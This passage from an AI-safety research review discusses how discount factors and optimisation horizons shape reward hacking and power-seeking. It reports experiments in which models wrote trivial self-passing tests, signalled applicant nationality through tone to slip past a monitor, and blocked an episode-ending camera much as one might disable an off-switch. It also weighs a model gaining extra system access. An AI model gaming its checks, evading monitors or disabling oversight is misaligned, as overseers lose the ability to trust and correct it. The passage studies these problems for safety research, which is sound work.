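Moving the agents between copies of the environment at every step reduced cooperation to near the baseline, because an agent no longer benefited from its own earlier moves. With ten agents and one-step intervals, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The fix didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more.

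These results measure cooperation with oneself, which isn't power-seeking. But they do show that γ sets the horizon of one training algorithm, and that a developer who trains many models and keeps the best may be selecting over a longer horizon.

### Limiting optimisation to one step

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward through behaviour that its designers don't want. Their method optimises each action only for its immediate reward, which is equivalent to γ = 0. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds a reward for actions that look likely to help later, without observing how they turn out.

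Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two-step episodes. In the first, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits the first step with the reward from the second, taught the model to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a sorting function, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned the input unchanged. The model trained one step at a time scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden ones.

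In the second test, the model summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone. In the data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality is 0.4. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher. A monitor would have penalised naming the nationality, and the model never did, but it described the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The model trained one step at a time scored about 0.4.

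A short optimisation horizon doesn't help if the reward itself depends on later outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone, even though it optimised only one step.

The third test comes closest to the question about power. An agent on a four-by-four grid gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then collect the reward twice. Blocking the camera keeps the episode going, much as disabling an off-switch would.

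Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps the agent optimised over, M, from 1 to 50, the full length of an episode. As M rose, the agent blocked the camera from more starting positions. The effect also appeared when they removed the overseer's reward, so that only M changed. In that version, agents with a small M often failed to push in any box. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could optimise over more steps without learning to block it.

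This test isolates the effect of the horizon, but it gives little evidence about trained networks because the researchers computed each policy exactly, from a full table of states. They also trained neural networks on the task, but compared only the longest and shortest horizons. Networks trained over the whole episode learned to block the camera, while networks trained one step at a time learned to push in a single box. One-step training also removed the behavior from a network that started out blocking the camera every time, which shows that the method changes the agent's incentive as well as what it tries.

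Optimising over M steps also differs from discounting, because M is a sharp cutoff. Suppose the intended route scores once, after 5 steps, and blocking the camera scores twice, after 10 and 20 steps. Ignoring the cost per step, an agent with a cutoff blocks the camera only if M is at least 20. An agent that discounts blocks it when γ⁵ + γ¹⁵ is greater than 1, or γ is above about 0.926. At that threshold, its effective horizon is about 14 steps, shorter than the 20-step plan it carries out.

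Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that a longer horizon always means more hacking. An agent can stumble on the first part of a long hack because that part is rewarded early, and then needs only a short horizon to finish it. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. Training with a longer horizon may also fail to produce the behaviour it rewards. In an experiment they left out of the main paper, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Training over the whole series should have taught them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did when trained one auction at a time.

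### Discounting and task length in language models

According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1, and the model often gets a single reward at the end of an episode. That reward is then the same however many steps the model takes. The length of the episode sets the horizon, whereas the theorems describe a limit in which the agent collects reward forever.

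In an episode of this kind, any extra step that raises the chance of success is worth taking if there is time for it. Suppose a model can raise its chance of success from 80% to 90% by taking five extra turns to get access to another system. The detour is worth taking when γ = 1, but for lower values only if γ⁵ exceeds 8/9, which means γ above about 0.977.

Some recent experiments lower γ, but they measure efficiency. In *GEM* (2025), researchers trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "larger" or "smaller". With a lower γ, the model took fewer turns and moved towards binary search, which needs at most six guesses.

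*ProCredit* (2026) describes a drawback of doing this. An extra turn that changes nothing multiplies all later reward by γ, which reduces that reward by a fraction 1−γ. This "length tax" doesn't depend on how the model uses the turn, so it would apply equally to gaining access, checking an answer, and asking for permission. In the experiments, discounting made models use fewer turns and lowered their accuracy, mostly on medium and hard tasks. A drop in power-seeking at low γ could therefore reflect a model that does less of everything.

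Farquhar and colleagues note that longer tasks give an agent more chances to tamper with oversight. If a model had a 1% chance of grabbing extra access on each turn, it would do so at least once in about 10% of ten-turn runs and 63% of hundred-turn runs, even with the same discount factor in both. An experiment that only lengthens the task can't separate this effect from a change in time preference.

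*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds where pressing a button makes the game last longer. They changed the reward instead of γ, using a reward function that encourages an agent to pick each available length equally often and to do as well as it can given the length. The agents came close to the best possible score on both counts. This suggests that training can directly remove a preference for longer episodes, at least in small worlds, but it leaves open how strong that preference would have been at different discount factors.
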